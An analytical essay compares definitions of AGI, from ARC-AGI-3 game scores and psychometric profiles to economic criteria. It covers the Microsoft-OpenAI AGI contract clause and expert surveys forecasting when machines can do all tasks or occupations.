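If economic tests measure general intelligence, a system's results on them should roughly match its results on other tests of general intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had very different results on the two kinds of test. It scored 99.9% in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that tests how efficiently a system learns, but 20.8% on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index (RLI). Either one of these tests is a poor measure of general intelligence, or they measure different parts of it.

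### Puzzles and games learned on the spot

ARC-AGI is Chollet's series of tests of how efficiently a solver acquires new skills. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Untrained people can solve the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, but the best entry in the 2025 contest scored only 24% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A year later the winning entry scored 91.25% and three others passed 85% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

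ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses simple turn-based games. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and then plan a way to win. The test measures whether a system finishes and how few actions it needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the foundation that runs the tests, reports that about 500 members of the public tried the games first. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who finished it.

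Each action gives the player a little more experience of the game, so the number of actions roughly measures the experience in Chollet's formula. ARC Prize defines AGI without reference to wages or occupations, as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

AI systems' scores on the ARC-AGI-3 test rose from near zero to near 100% within a few months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and by late November ARC Prize's leaderboard listed GPT-6.2 at 100%.

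### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

ARC Prize confirmed Astra's score of 99.9%, but on the same day it published a score of 62.7% for the same model on the same games. The two runs differed in the harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models. It let Astra carry forward only the notes that the model chose to write for itself. The "provider adapter" harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long sessions so that the model could go on using them, which is called compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six settings for how much the model reasons:

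| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The 99.9% is the best of six results, but the worst is 96.7%, so picking the best made little difference. The best run with the adapter also cost less, $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the best run on the standard harness.

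OpenAI had noticed the effect of the harness before it released Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled its researchers, because the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the scores tripled when retained reasoning and compaction were turned on. In one game, Sol solved all six levels with these settings, while no leading model had got past the first level on the standard harness.

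OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists only the higher score. A footnote explains that OpenAI used its own harness and that the changes "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the result to the software, which is too harsh because the adapter gave Astra no information about the games. It let the model remember its own reasoning, as human players do, and a person who forgot their reasoning after each move would probably play badly too. The higher score seems at least as fair for a comparison with people. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under identical conditions, and ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to cope with it.

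The choice of harness can change which model comes first. Faisal reports that on the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 49.8%. With adapters, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% and the other two score between 97% and 98%. Scores on paid work also depend on the set-up, since the RLI's creators gave agents far more time and software in July 2026 than in the first round.

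### What success at the games shows

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The baseline excludes players who gave up, so Astra was more efficient than the typical successful player. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Instead, it found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually needs about as few actions as a person.

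Astra also recorded each game in a shorthand it made up as it played. In one game it noted the length of each coloured mechanism, the position of the controls, and the order in which to extend and retract the parts. This looks much more like working out the rules than searching a table of stored situations for a near match, which is how Chollet thought the systems of 2019 worked.

But counting actions does not measure how well a system was prepared. Someone who has played thousands of puzzle games will need fewer moves in a new one than someone who has played none, and the same is presumably true of models. Hiding the test games prevents developers from training on them, but developers can still train on imitations.

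A narrow system can get a respectable score on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. It presumably can't do much besides these puzzles. Its score was higher than the 2025 contest winner's, though the two were tested on different sets of puzzles.

A high score can also depend heavily on engineers' work. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system built on a compressed open-source model. For the games, its agents test guesses about the rules in short bursts of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. The system scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard without training on the test games. Frieder attributes such performance to many complementary design and training choices. The agents learn each game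 themselves, using a method that a person designed.

ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do but says that it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. The foundation had already said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. Its tests are meant to find things that people can do and AI can't, so a failure is supposed to show a gap in a system's abilities. When AI passes one test, the foundation moves on to a harder one. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will focus on inventing new ideas.

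According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet nevertheless said that progress had been twice as fast as he predicted, and he now expects AGI sooner. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised language models, is more cautious. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he is impressed that Astra built symbolic models of the games, but he does not know how robust that ability is. He suspects that the model will have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

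### Learning before working

OpenAI's announcement includes several tests of work. Comparing Astra's results with its predecessor's shows how far its improvement at unfamiliar games was accompanied by improvement on these tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| OpenAI's internal data science tasks | 30.5% | 40.9% |
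| OpenAI's internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 |

Scores rose eightfold on the games, more than doubled on business workflows, and barely changed on design tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Astra only matches Sol.

Astra's low RLI score is not good evidence that it lacks general intelligence. The people who set the human baseline for the games would probably do badly on the RLI too, since few of them could draw up floor plans, animate an advertisement and model jewellery in 3D. It is normal for a person to be able to learn a new game within minutes but unable to do most freelance trades.

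Those people could learn one of the trades, though, given months or years. ARC-AGI-3 does not show whether Astra could, because each game is short and self-contained. An article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), points out that Astra doesn't keep the notation it invents after each use and can't build on it in later tasks. An employee who forgot every project as soon as it ended would never get much better at the job.

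Feedback in a job is also slower and less clear than in a game. Huxiu describes an AI-run shop in San Francisco that lost $62,000 in its first four months, fell behind on the rent and approved its staff's requests for leave without much thought. A player in ARC-AGI-3 can press a button and see at once what it does, whereas a shop manager who approves too much leave may not notice the problem until weeks later, and may then blame something else.

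A tester could help explain the gap by giving Astra several weeks of practice and criticism in one trade, such as drawing floor plans, and then new projects from that trade. If its score rose about as much as a human trainee's, the low first score probably reflected missing skills. If the score barely rose, the games had tested a kind of learning too brief to be much use in a job.

Earlier in 2026, results on a different economic test showed the opposite disagreement. In February, GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat professionals on 74% of the office tasks in GDPval, yet three months later the newer GPT-5.5 scored less than 1% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether models can learn simple games. The standard harness probably explains some of the low score, but even three times that score would be below 2%. We would expect this gap between the two tests if GDPval gives false passes.

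### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It measures these abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on human test scores. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. The paper adapts tests designed for people to measure ten of the broad abilities. Each is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

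| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

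The scores are uneven, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories. The memory tests include recalling the gist of a story and remembering a particular user's corrections over time. On-the-spot reasoning includes working out an unstated rule from feedback, which ARC-AGI-3 also requires.

Hendrycks and colleagues say their definition is about "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". They compare a system with one educated person, not with everyone's combined expertise, and they don't claim that the score predicts automation. In the month they published it, AI was more than halfway to AGI by their measure, but the best agent passed only 2.5% of the RLI's projects.

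The same abilities could produce both results, because Hendrycks and colleagues add up points across abilities, while a freelance project can fail because the system lacks one ability. Suppose a project needs six abilities and a system has an independent 57% chance of being good enough at each. It would complete 0.57⁶, or about 3%, of such projects. As its abilities improved, its completion rate would stay low at first and then rise quickly, reaching 53% when the chance for each ability was 90%.

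Adding up points also hides serious gaps. A system that got zero for storing memories and full marks on everything else would score 90%, although it could never get to know a new colleague. Equal weights are a choice, just as weighting occupations by wages is, and Hendrycks and colleagues made it to favour breadth.

The test can fail people who are generally intelligent. A deaf professor would lose most of the 10 points for auditory processing and some for working memory, and so would score well short of AGI. Wechsler objected to verbal intelligence tests for the same reason.

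The theory's ten abilities also come from patterns in human test scores, and hardly any human combines GPT-5's skill at mathematics with its inability to store memories. Hendrycks and colleagues test narrow abilities separately, partly because a system might pass a general task by compensating for a weakness. Astra's notes in ARC-AGI-3 may be an example, since written notes can make up for a poor memory during a short game.

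### Levels and time limits

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate a system's performance separately from the range of tasks it covers. This lets them call AlphaFold, which only predicts protein structures, superhuman but narrow. Aguilera Briones recounts that they placed the leading language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI", and found that no public system had reached "Competent AGI".

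They made that judgement in 2023, and repeating it today would be difficult because their proposal has no fixed list of tasks. The rating of a system with uneven abilities may depend on which tasks are listed. If a system surpassed every human at 45 of 100 cognitive tasks and performed like a beginner on the rest, it would still be "Emerging", because it would match a median skilled adult on fewer than half. If the tester dropped 15 of the tasks it did poorly, it would be "Competent". By September 2026, Huxiu was describing Google DeepMind's definition of AGI as a cognitive profile, which is closer to the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues than to a single level.

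Ngo suggested in 2023 that definitions should include a time limit. He calls a system a *t*-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t* to do the task. A one-month AGI, for example, has to beat experts who get a month for each task. This replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a scale, which is relevant to employment because some jobs consist of short tasks and others of long projects.

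The proposal works best if a system's ability declines steadily as tasks get longer. That was not so on the RLI, where agents did no worse on the projects that took people longer. Huxiu reports that Astra could work alone for 12 hours with 50% reliability, but for only 70 minutes with 80% reliability. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour of work, the second figure would be

12 hours × log(0.8) ÷ log(0.5) ≈ 3.9 hours.

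The actual figure is less than a third of this, so Astra must fail at short tasks more often than we would expect from its success at long ones. A single value of *t* would therefore describe its abilities poorly.

### Is there a general factor in AI scores?

The management scholar Ethan Mollick titled a November 2026 essay "Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI". The term "Jagged AGI" implies that a system could be general and still have uneven abilities. People's abilities are also uneven, though less so, and the general factor still accounts for about half the variance in their IQ test scores.

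AI scores seem to have an even stronger general factor. At the average correlation of 0.79 that Zhu found between twelve benchmarks, the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, accounts for at least

(1 + 11 × 0.79) ÷ 12 ≈ 81%

of the variance.

This figure may reflect progress more than intelligence, because newer and larger models beat older and smaller ones on most benchmarks. Similarly, if a psychologist tested children aged four to sixteen, scores in every subject would correlate strongly because older children are better at almost everything. To find out whether the abilities are related apart from the effect of age, the psychologist would compare children of the same age. A fairer analysis of models would compare those from the same generation.

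Tests meant to sum up a model's general ability agreed poorly on the leading models of September 2026. Pixel Magazine notes that Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, put Astra clearly first. Artificial Analysis' index put Astra level with GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

OpenAI's tables give five models' scores on ARC-AGI-2, AutomationBench and the Artificial Analysis index. The rank correlation between ARC-AGI-2 and AutomationBench is 0.6, and between ARC-AGI-2 and the index it is −0.6. With only five models, a correlation of 0.6 would arise by chance more than one time in six, so these figures are weak evidence about the underlying abilities. They do show that a leading model's rank on one test can be a poor guide to its rank on another.

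Scores on paid work are even harder to relate to a general factor. Three models with almost the same score on ARC-AGI-2 did very differently on the RLI:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | RLI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.3% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 41.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 20.8% |

ARC-AGI-2 is now so easy for Fable 5.2 and Astra that their scores barely differ. Yet Fable 5.2 is twice as successful at paid projects, because of something the test does not measure. ARC-AGI-3 might distinguish them better, since Fable 5.2 beats Astra 81.2% to 62.7% on the standard harness. But with adapters, Astra is slightly ahead.

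To find out how strongly paid work depends on a general factor, researchers would need to run dozens of models released at about the same time on the same projects. At Fable 5's limit of $150 per project, the RLI's 240 projects would cost up to $36,000 per model, so testing 30 models could cost more than $1 million.

### Verdicts by type of definition

Aguilera Briones groups definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement, then applies each group to the claim that AI's success at many cognitive tasks already makes it AGI.

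| Family | What counts as an achievement | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Doing tasks well | Certified |
| Economic | Replacing human labour | Indeterminate |
| Capability levels | A position on a scale | Not certified |
| Psychometric | A profile of abilities | Not certified |
| Skill acquisition | Learning efficiently | Not certified |
| Deflationary | Nothing | Refuses to answer yes or no |

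One person chose the definitions, scored them and applied them to the claim, and Aguilera Briones accepts that independent raters still need to test the method. Those raters might sort the definitions differently. For example, OpenAI's Charter describes systems that "outperform humans", so a rater could reasonably put it in the performance family, where the claim succeeds, instead of the economic family, where the verdict is open.

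The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and the verdict on skill acquisition is the most out of date. Aguilera Briones cited the 24% score in the 2025 contest as evidence of how far AI was from learning like a person. Contest entries have since passed 90% on the same test, and leading models have surpassed the human baseline on a harder one. The case that AGI has arrived, or nearly has, is now much stronger under a definition based on efficient learning than under one based on replacing workers.

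Huxiu argues that the conflicting verdicts are themselves evidence that AGI has not arrived, because its arrival would have ended the dispute. This would be right if everyone required a system to pass every test. But someone who thinks efficient learning is enough has no reason to wait for a system's RLI results before calling it AGI, while someone who cares about jobs need not be satisfied by its performance in a game.

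## How have economic definitions fared in contracts and forecasts?

Economic definitions of AGI have had practical uses since at least 2019. Microsoft and OpenAI made one a condition in a contract worth billions of dollars, but the AGI clause lasted less than seven years and OpenAI never invoked it. Forecasters have asked AI researchers when machines will meet other economic definitions, and the dates they got differ by decades depending on how they worded the question.

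### A contract that would end at AGI

In July 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's Charter.

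OpenAI alone could decide when a system had met this vague definition. Fortune (2025) reports that this caused tension, because Microsoft was said to worry that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

A 2023 agreement reportedly added a profit threshold to OpenAI's definition of AGI. In December 2024 the news site The Information described documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the documents, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were due, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit condition as an addition to the Charter-like definition, so a very profitable system that could not do most work would not have qualified. Many people nonetheless took theemphasis on profit to mean that AGI was now whatever made $100 billion.

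The threshold came from the investors' terms, not from a measure of what machines can do. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 aimed for $92 billion on an investment of about $13 billion, or seven times its money. If the early investors had put in half as much on the same terms, the threshold would presumably have been about $50 billion, even if the machine's abilities were the same.

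The condition made sense as protection for investors, because Microsoft would keep its rights at least until OpenAI could pay what it had promised. But it would have produced false negatives as part of a test of general intelligence. If OpenAI built a system that could do every job and three competitors did the same a month later, competition could push prices so low that none of the four companies ever made $100 billion.

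The condition was also less precise than it looked because it concerned the ability to generate profits. OpenAI could have argued that a new system met it before the system had earned anything. Unless the agreement set a deadline, a product that made $2 billion a year in profit would also have met it, because it could generate $100 billion over 50 years.

### The expert panel and the end of the clause

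On October 28, 2025, the companies announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) listed what still depended on AGI:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and the exclusive right of its cloud service, Azure, to offer OpenAI's models to developers
- OpenAI's payments to Microsoft of a share of its revenue
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030

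Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI, so it had less to lose from a declaration than before. But the panel's verdict could still affect large payments. For example, if OpenAI owed Microsoft $5 billion a year and the panel verified AGI two years before the payments would otherwise have ended, OpenAI would pay Microsoft $10 billion less.

With so much at stake, it was sensible to give the final decision to an impartial panel instead of OpenAI. But the definition is still vague, and the announcement gave no standard for the panel to apply. Two honest panels could disagree about whether a system like Ledger does "most" work, depending on whether they counted wages or workers, and that choice would decide who got the $10 billion.

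In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. On April 27, they agreed to remove AGI from the payment terms. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. OpenAI (2026) adds that Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

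Willison and The Verge both took the new wording to mean that the AGI clause was dead. The companies did not say why they had changed the terms. Aguilera Briones warns against guessing at their motives, and points out that they have not said whether the expert panel still has any role. The companies may have found the definition unworkable, or they may have traded the clause for other changes they wanted, such as OpenAI's freedom to sell through other cloud providers.

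The new terms still contain an economic criterion, the cap on total payments. Like the $100 billion threshold, the cap is a sum of money, but accountants can tell when OpenAI has reached it without anyone having to decide whether a machine is intelligent.

A trial that spring also proceeded without a definition of AGI. Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. The Information reports that AGI came up constantly at the trial but that the lawyers hardly discussed it directly. The judge told the jury that "this isn't a technical case", because the question was whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

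### The "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, a little over four months after the clause ended. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes these remarks from The New Stack and concludes that Brockman was using "AGI" as a marketing term.

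OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

Journalists had to supply a definition, and they chose different ones. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) explained the claim using the Charter's definition, which is about economically valuable work. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) used OpenAI's other definition, systems that are generally smarter than humans. The evidence against the claim is stronger under the Charter's definition, because Astra completed only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Reporters also disagreed about who was making the claim. Franzen attributed it to the company, while *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne,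 2026) reported that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI.

Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He was using a strict standard, under which AGI must match all human cognitive abilities. Under the Charter's definition, Astra could fail at many such things and still be AGI, since employers don't pay for most of what eight-year-olds do.

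Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, criticised both of OpenAI's definitions, asking why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence and which humans a system has to be smarter than. She does not believe Astra is AGI, because no definition or measure is stable enough to judge it by. That is a good reason to reject Brockman's claim as unsupported, but a weaker reason to conclude that Astra is not AGI, because nobody can show that without a stable definition either.

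The end of the clause made such claims much safer for OpenAI. Six months earlier, a remark like Brockman's might have started a dispute with Microsoft over whether OpenAI had declared AGI, and the panel might have had to settle it. In September the only immediate effect was publicity, because Microsoft no longer had a contractual reason to object and OpenAI did not have to prove the claim.

The contract therefore never led to a decision on whether any AI system was AGI. But it shows that a definition can be good enough for a mission statement and too vague for a contract, where each side gains from a different reading. Aguilera Briones adds that Microsoft and OpenAI could at least renegotiate when the arrangement stopped suiting them. A government that wrote OpenAI's definition into law would have no say if OpenAI later changed what it meant by AGI.

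### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

Forecasters don't have the same financial interest in the verdict, but their results also depend heavily on the definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. The survey asked 1,714 of them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns every task, and 774 about full automation of labour, which concerns every occupation.

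Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2035, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2090. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows the years in which each average curve reaches 10% and 50%.

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 50% chance in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
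| Every occupation (full automation of labour) | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The 69-year gap is hard to justify, since occupations are made up of tasks, and an earlier survey also found a large gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey in the series, calls the two questions "logically similar", but its 352 respondents put a 50% chance of full automation 122 years away.

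The answers about tasks are also inconsistent with each other. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve long-standing problems in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem. That is three years after the date by which they thought machines could probably do every task. The difference could easily be chance, since only about 250 people estimated each task, but it suggests that respondents did not base their answer about "every task" on answers about particular ones.

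Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several explanations.

**Disruption.** Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science. Some respondents who weren't told this may have allowed for wars or other disasters. But that alone would add 69 years only if they thought a very long interruption was quite likely.

Respondents may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including manual work. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, because they expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house by about 2040.

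When asked about occupations, respondents may have ignored the instruction to consider feasibility rather than adoption, because automating an occupation sounds like replacing the people in it. Someone who imagines machines replacing all surgeons will give a later date than someone who imagines a machine that can perform surgery.

Before the question about full automation, respondents estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would become automatable, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last. Thinking about a particularly difficult job may have reminded them of obstacles they would not think of when asked about "every task". The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics, the respondents' own field, whose difficulties they know best.

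The last two explanations seem the most plausible, but the survey can't distinguish between them. Researchers could do so by asking some respondents about full automation without the examples and asking others to give separate dates for feasibility and adoption.

Other details of wording affect the forecasts too. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, and the second group's after 34. The published date of 2047 combines these two results, roughly 2040 and 2057.

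All these forecast dates are now outdated. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture within three years of the survey, although respondents had expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems. The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is still informative, because researchers from the same population made both at the same time, so later progress cannot explain it.

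### Asking for a share of work or a measurable effect

A survey can ask how much work machines will be able to do, instead of asking about all work. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked this of people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought AI could feasibly automate 21.5% of the tasks people were then paid to do, and expected this to rise to 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The median forecasts gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of these tasks after 25 years and 99% of them after 50.

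Based on these answers, machines would become able to do "most" paid tasks between 2023 and 2028, but 99% of them only in 2068. The same answers could therefore support a claim that AGI was either ten or fifty years away, depending on whether the definition required "most" tasks or "nearly all".

More recent surveys often avoid the term "AGI" and ask about AI's effects. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a series of monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts and the public. For one question, respondents predict AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by how much they change the world. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that between summer 2025 and spring 2026, both experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting came to expect a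 larger impact.

Wording caused trouble here too, and the organisers corrected an early report after a critic pointed out an error about one question. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* trace the error to the question's "metaprediction" framing, in which people forecast what others will judge rather than the event itself. For example, a respondent might think that rapid progress has a 30% chance but expect only 20% of the panel to agree afterwards that it has happened.

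Between October 2025 and February 2026, about 560 economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and members of the public answered another survey on AI's economic effects. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that 61% of the economists expected moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Yet the experts' median forecast for annual economic growth was only 2.5%.

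The economists also forecast what share of American adults would be in the labour force, meaning that they have a job or are looking for one. The share was 62.6% in 2025. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives their forecasts for 2050:

| AI progress | Share of adults in the labour force in 2050 |
|---|---|
| Slow | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 55.0% |

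Even with rapid progress, these economists expected most adults to be working or looking for work in 2050. They expected the share to fall by 3.4 percentage points with slow progress, presumably in part because the population is ageing, and by a further 4.2 points with rapid progress. They were very uncertain, with 10th and 90th percentile forecasts of 45.5% and 61.0% for rapid progress. If they are right, a forecaster who waited for people to leave the labour force before announcing AGI might wait a very long time, however capable the machines were.

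### Questions that tests settle and questions that money settles

Survey questions can be about events that nobody could ever verify, such as a machine becoming able to do every task. Questions on websites where people bet on or score forecasts have to be verifiable, because someone eventually has to decide who was right. They need resolution rules, which state exactly what has to happen for the answer to be yes.

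A long-running Metaculus question about the first "general AI" requires one system to pass a two-hour Turing test with adversarial judges, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and score highly on specified tests of knowledge and programming. The rules don't require the system to be better than humans at everything, though people sometimes cite the forecast date as if they did. A system could meet every requirement and still be unable to run a shop. A system that could do every office job could also fail the model car test because it lacked good robot hands.

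Metaculus's question about Suleyman's test depends on whether an AI can make $1 million, and Manifold's market on human-level AI depends on whether AI can serve as a drop-in remote worker. Money is easy to count, but the rules also have to set how much human help is allowed. Resolving the remote worker market takes more judgement.

The dates for the two kinds of criterion are now far apart, as the table shows.

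| Criterion | Kind | When people answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 | Test | | Reached in September 2026 |
| AI turns $100,000 into $1 million | Money | November 2025 | 17.8% chance before 2030 |
| AI can do 90% of paid tasks | Work | 2018 | 50% chance by 2043 |
| AI can do every task | Work | 2023 | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI can do every occupation | Work | 2023 | 50% chance by 2116 |

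Some of the difference arises because different people answered the questions in different years, and the older answers would probably be earlier if given today. The test is also only one of many, and a harder one might go unmet for years. But machines have already met a test designed to measure efficient learning, while forecasts for economic criteria range from a few years away to the next century, so a date for AGI is not very informative without its criterion.

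Questions based on tests can also become useless faster. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose so fast that a question about when AI would reach 50% would have been informative for only a few months. A question about the labour force can stay open for decades without losing its meaning, because the statistics will still measure something that governments care about.

### Where an economic criterion is the right one

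A finance ministry that wants to know how many people will pay income tax in 2050 should ask about the size of the labour force. In a country with 200 million adults, the forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress differ by 8.4 million workers. The ministry doesn't need to know whether the machines that replaced those workers are generally intelligent, or whether the work was taken over by one system or many.

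Employment figures are a poor test of intelligence because prices and laws also affect them. Those effects are useful to the ministry, however, because a worker whose job is protected by law still pays tax.

Forecasts by occupation are useful to students and training providers. The economists in the 2025–26 survey ranked clerical workers, assemblers and machine operators near the bottom for expected employment growth through 2030. Someone deciding whether to take a clerical course can use that ranking without having an opinion about AGI.

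A company that buys AI services mainly needs to know when AI will do a particular job more cheaply than its current staff. A question like the HLMI one, limited to that job, would suit the company because it includes cost. A laboratory's announcement that its system is as intelligent as a person would be much less useful, since the system might cost more than the staff.

Economic criteria are less suitable for deciding when to introduce safety measures. Newman's warning sign, the displacement of workers, may appear long after machines become able to do the work. If the delay is five years, a government that waits for the employment figures will act five years late. It would do better to test for the dangerous abilities directly and use employment figures only for decisions about employment.
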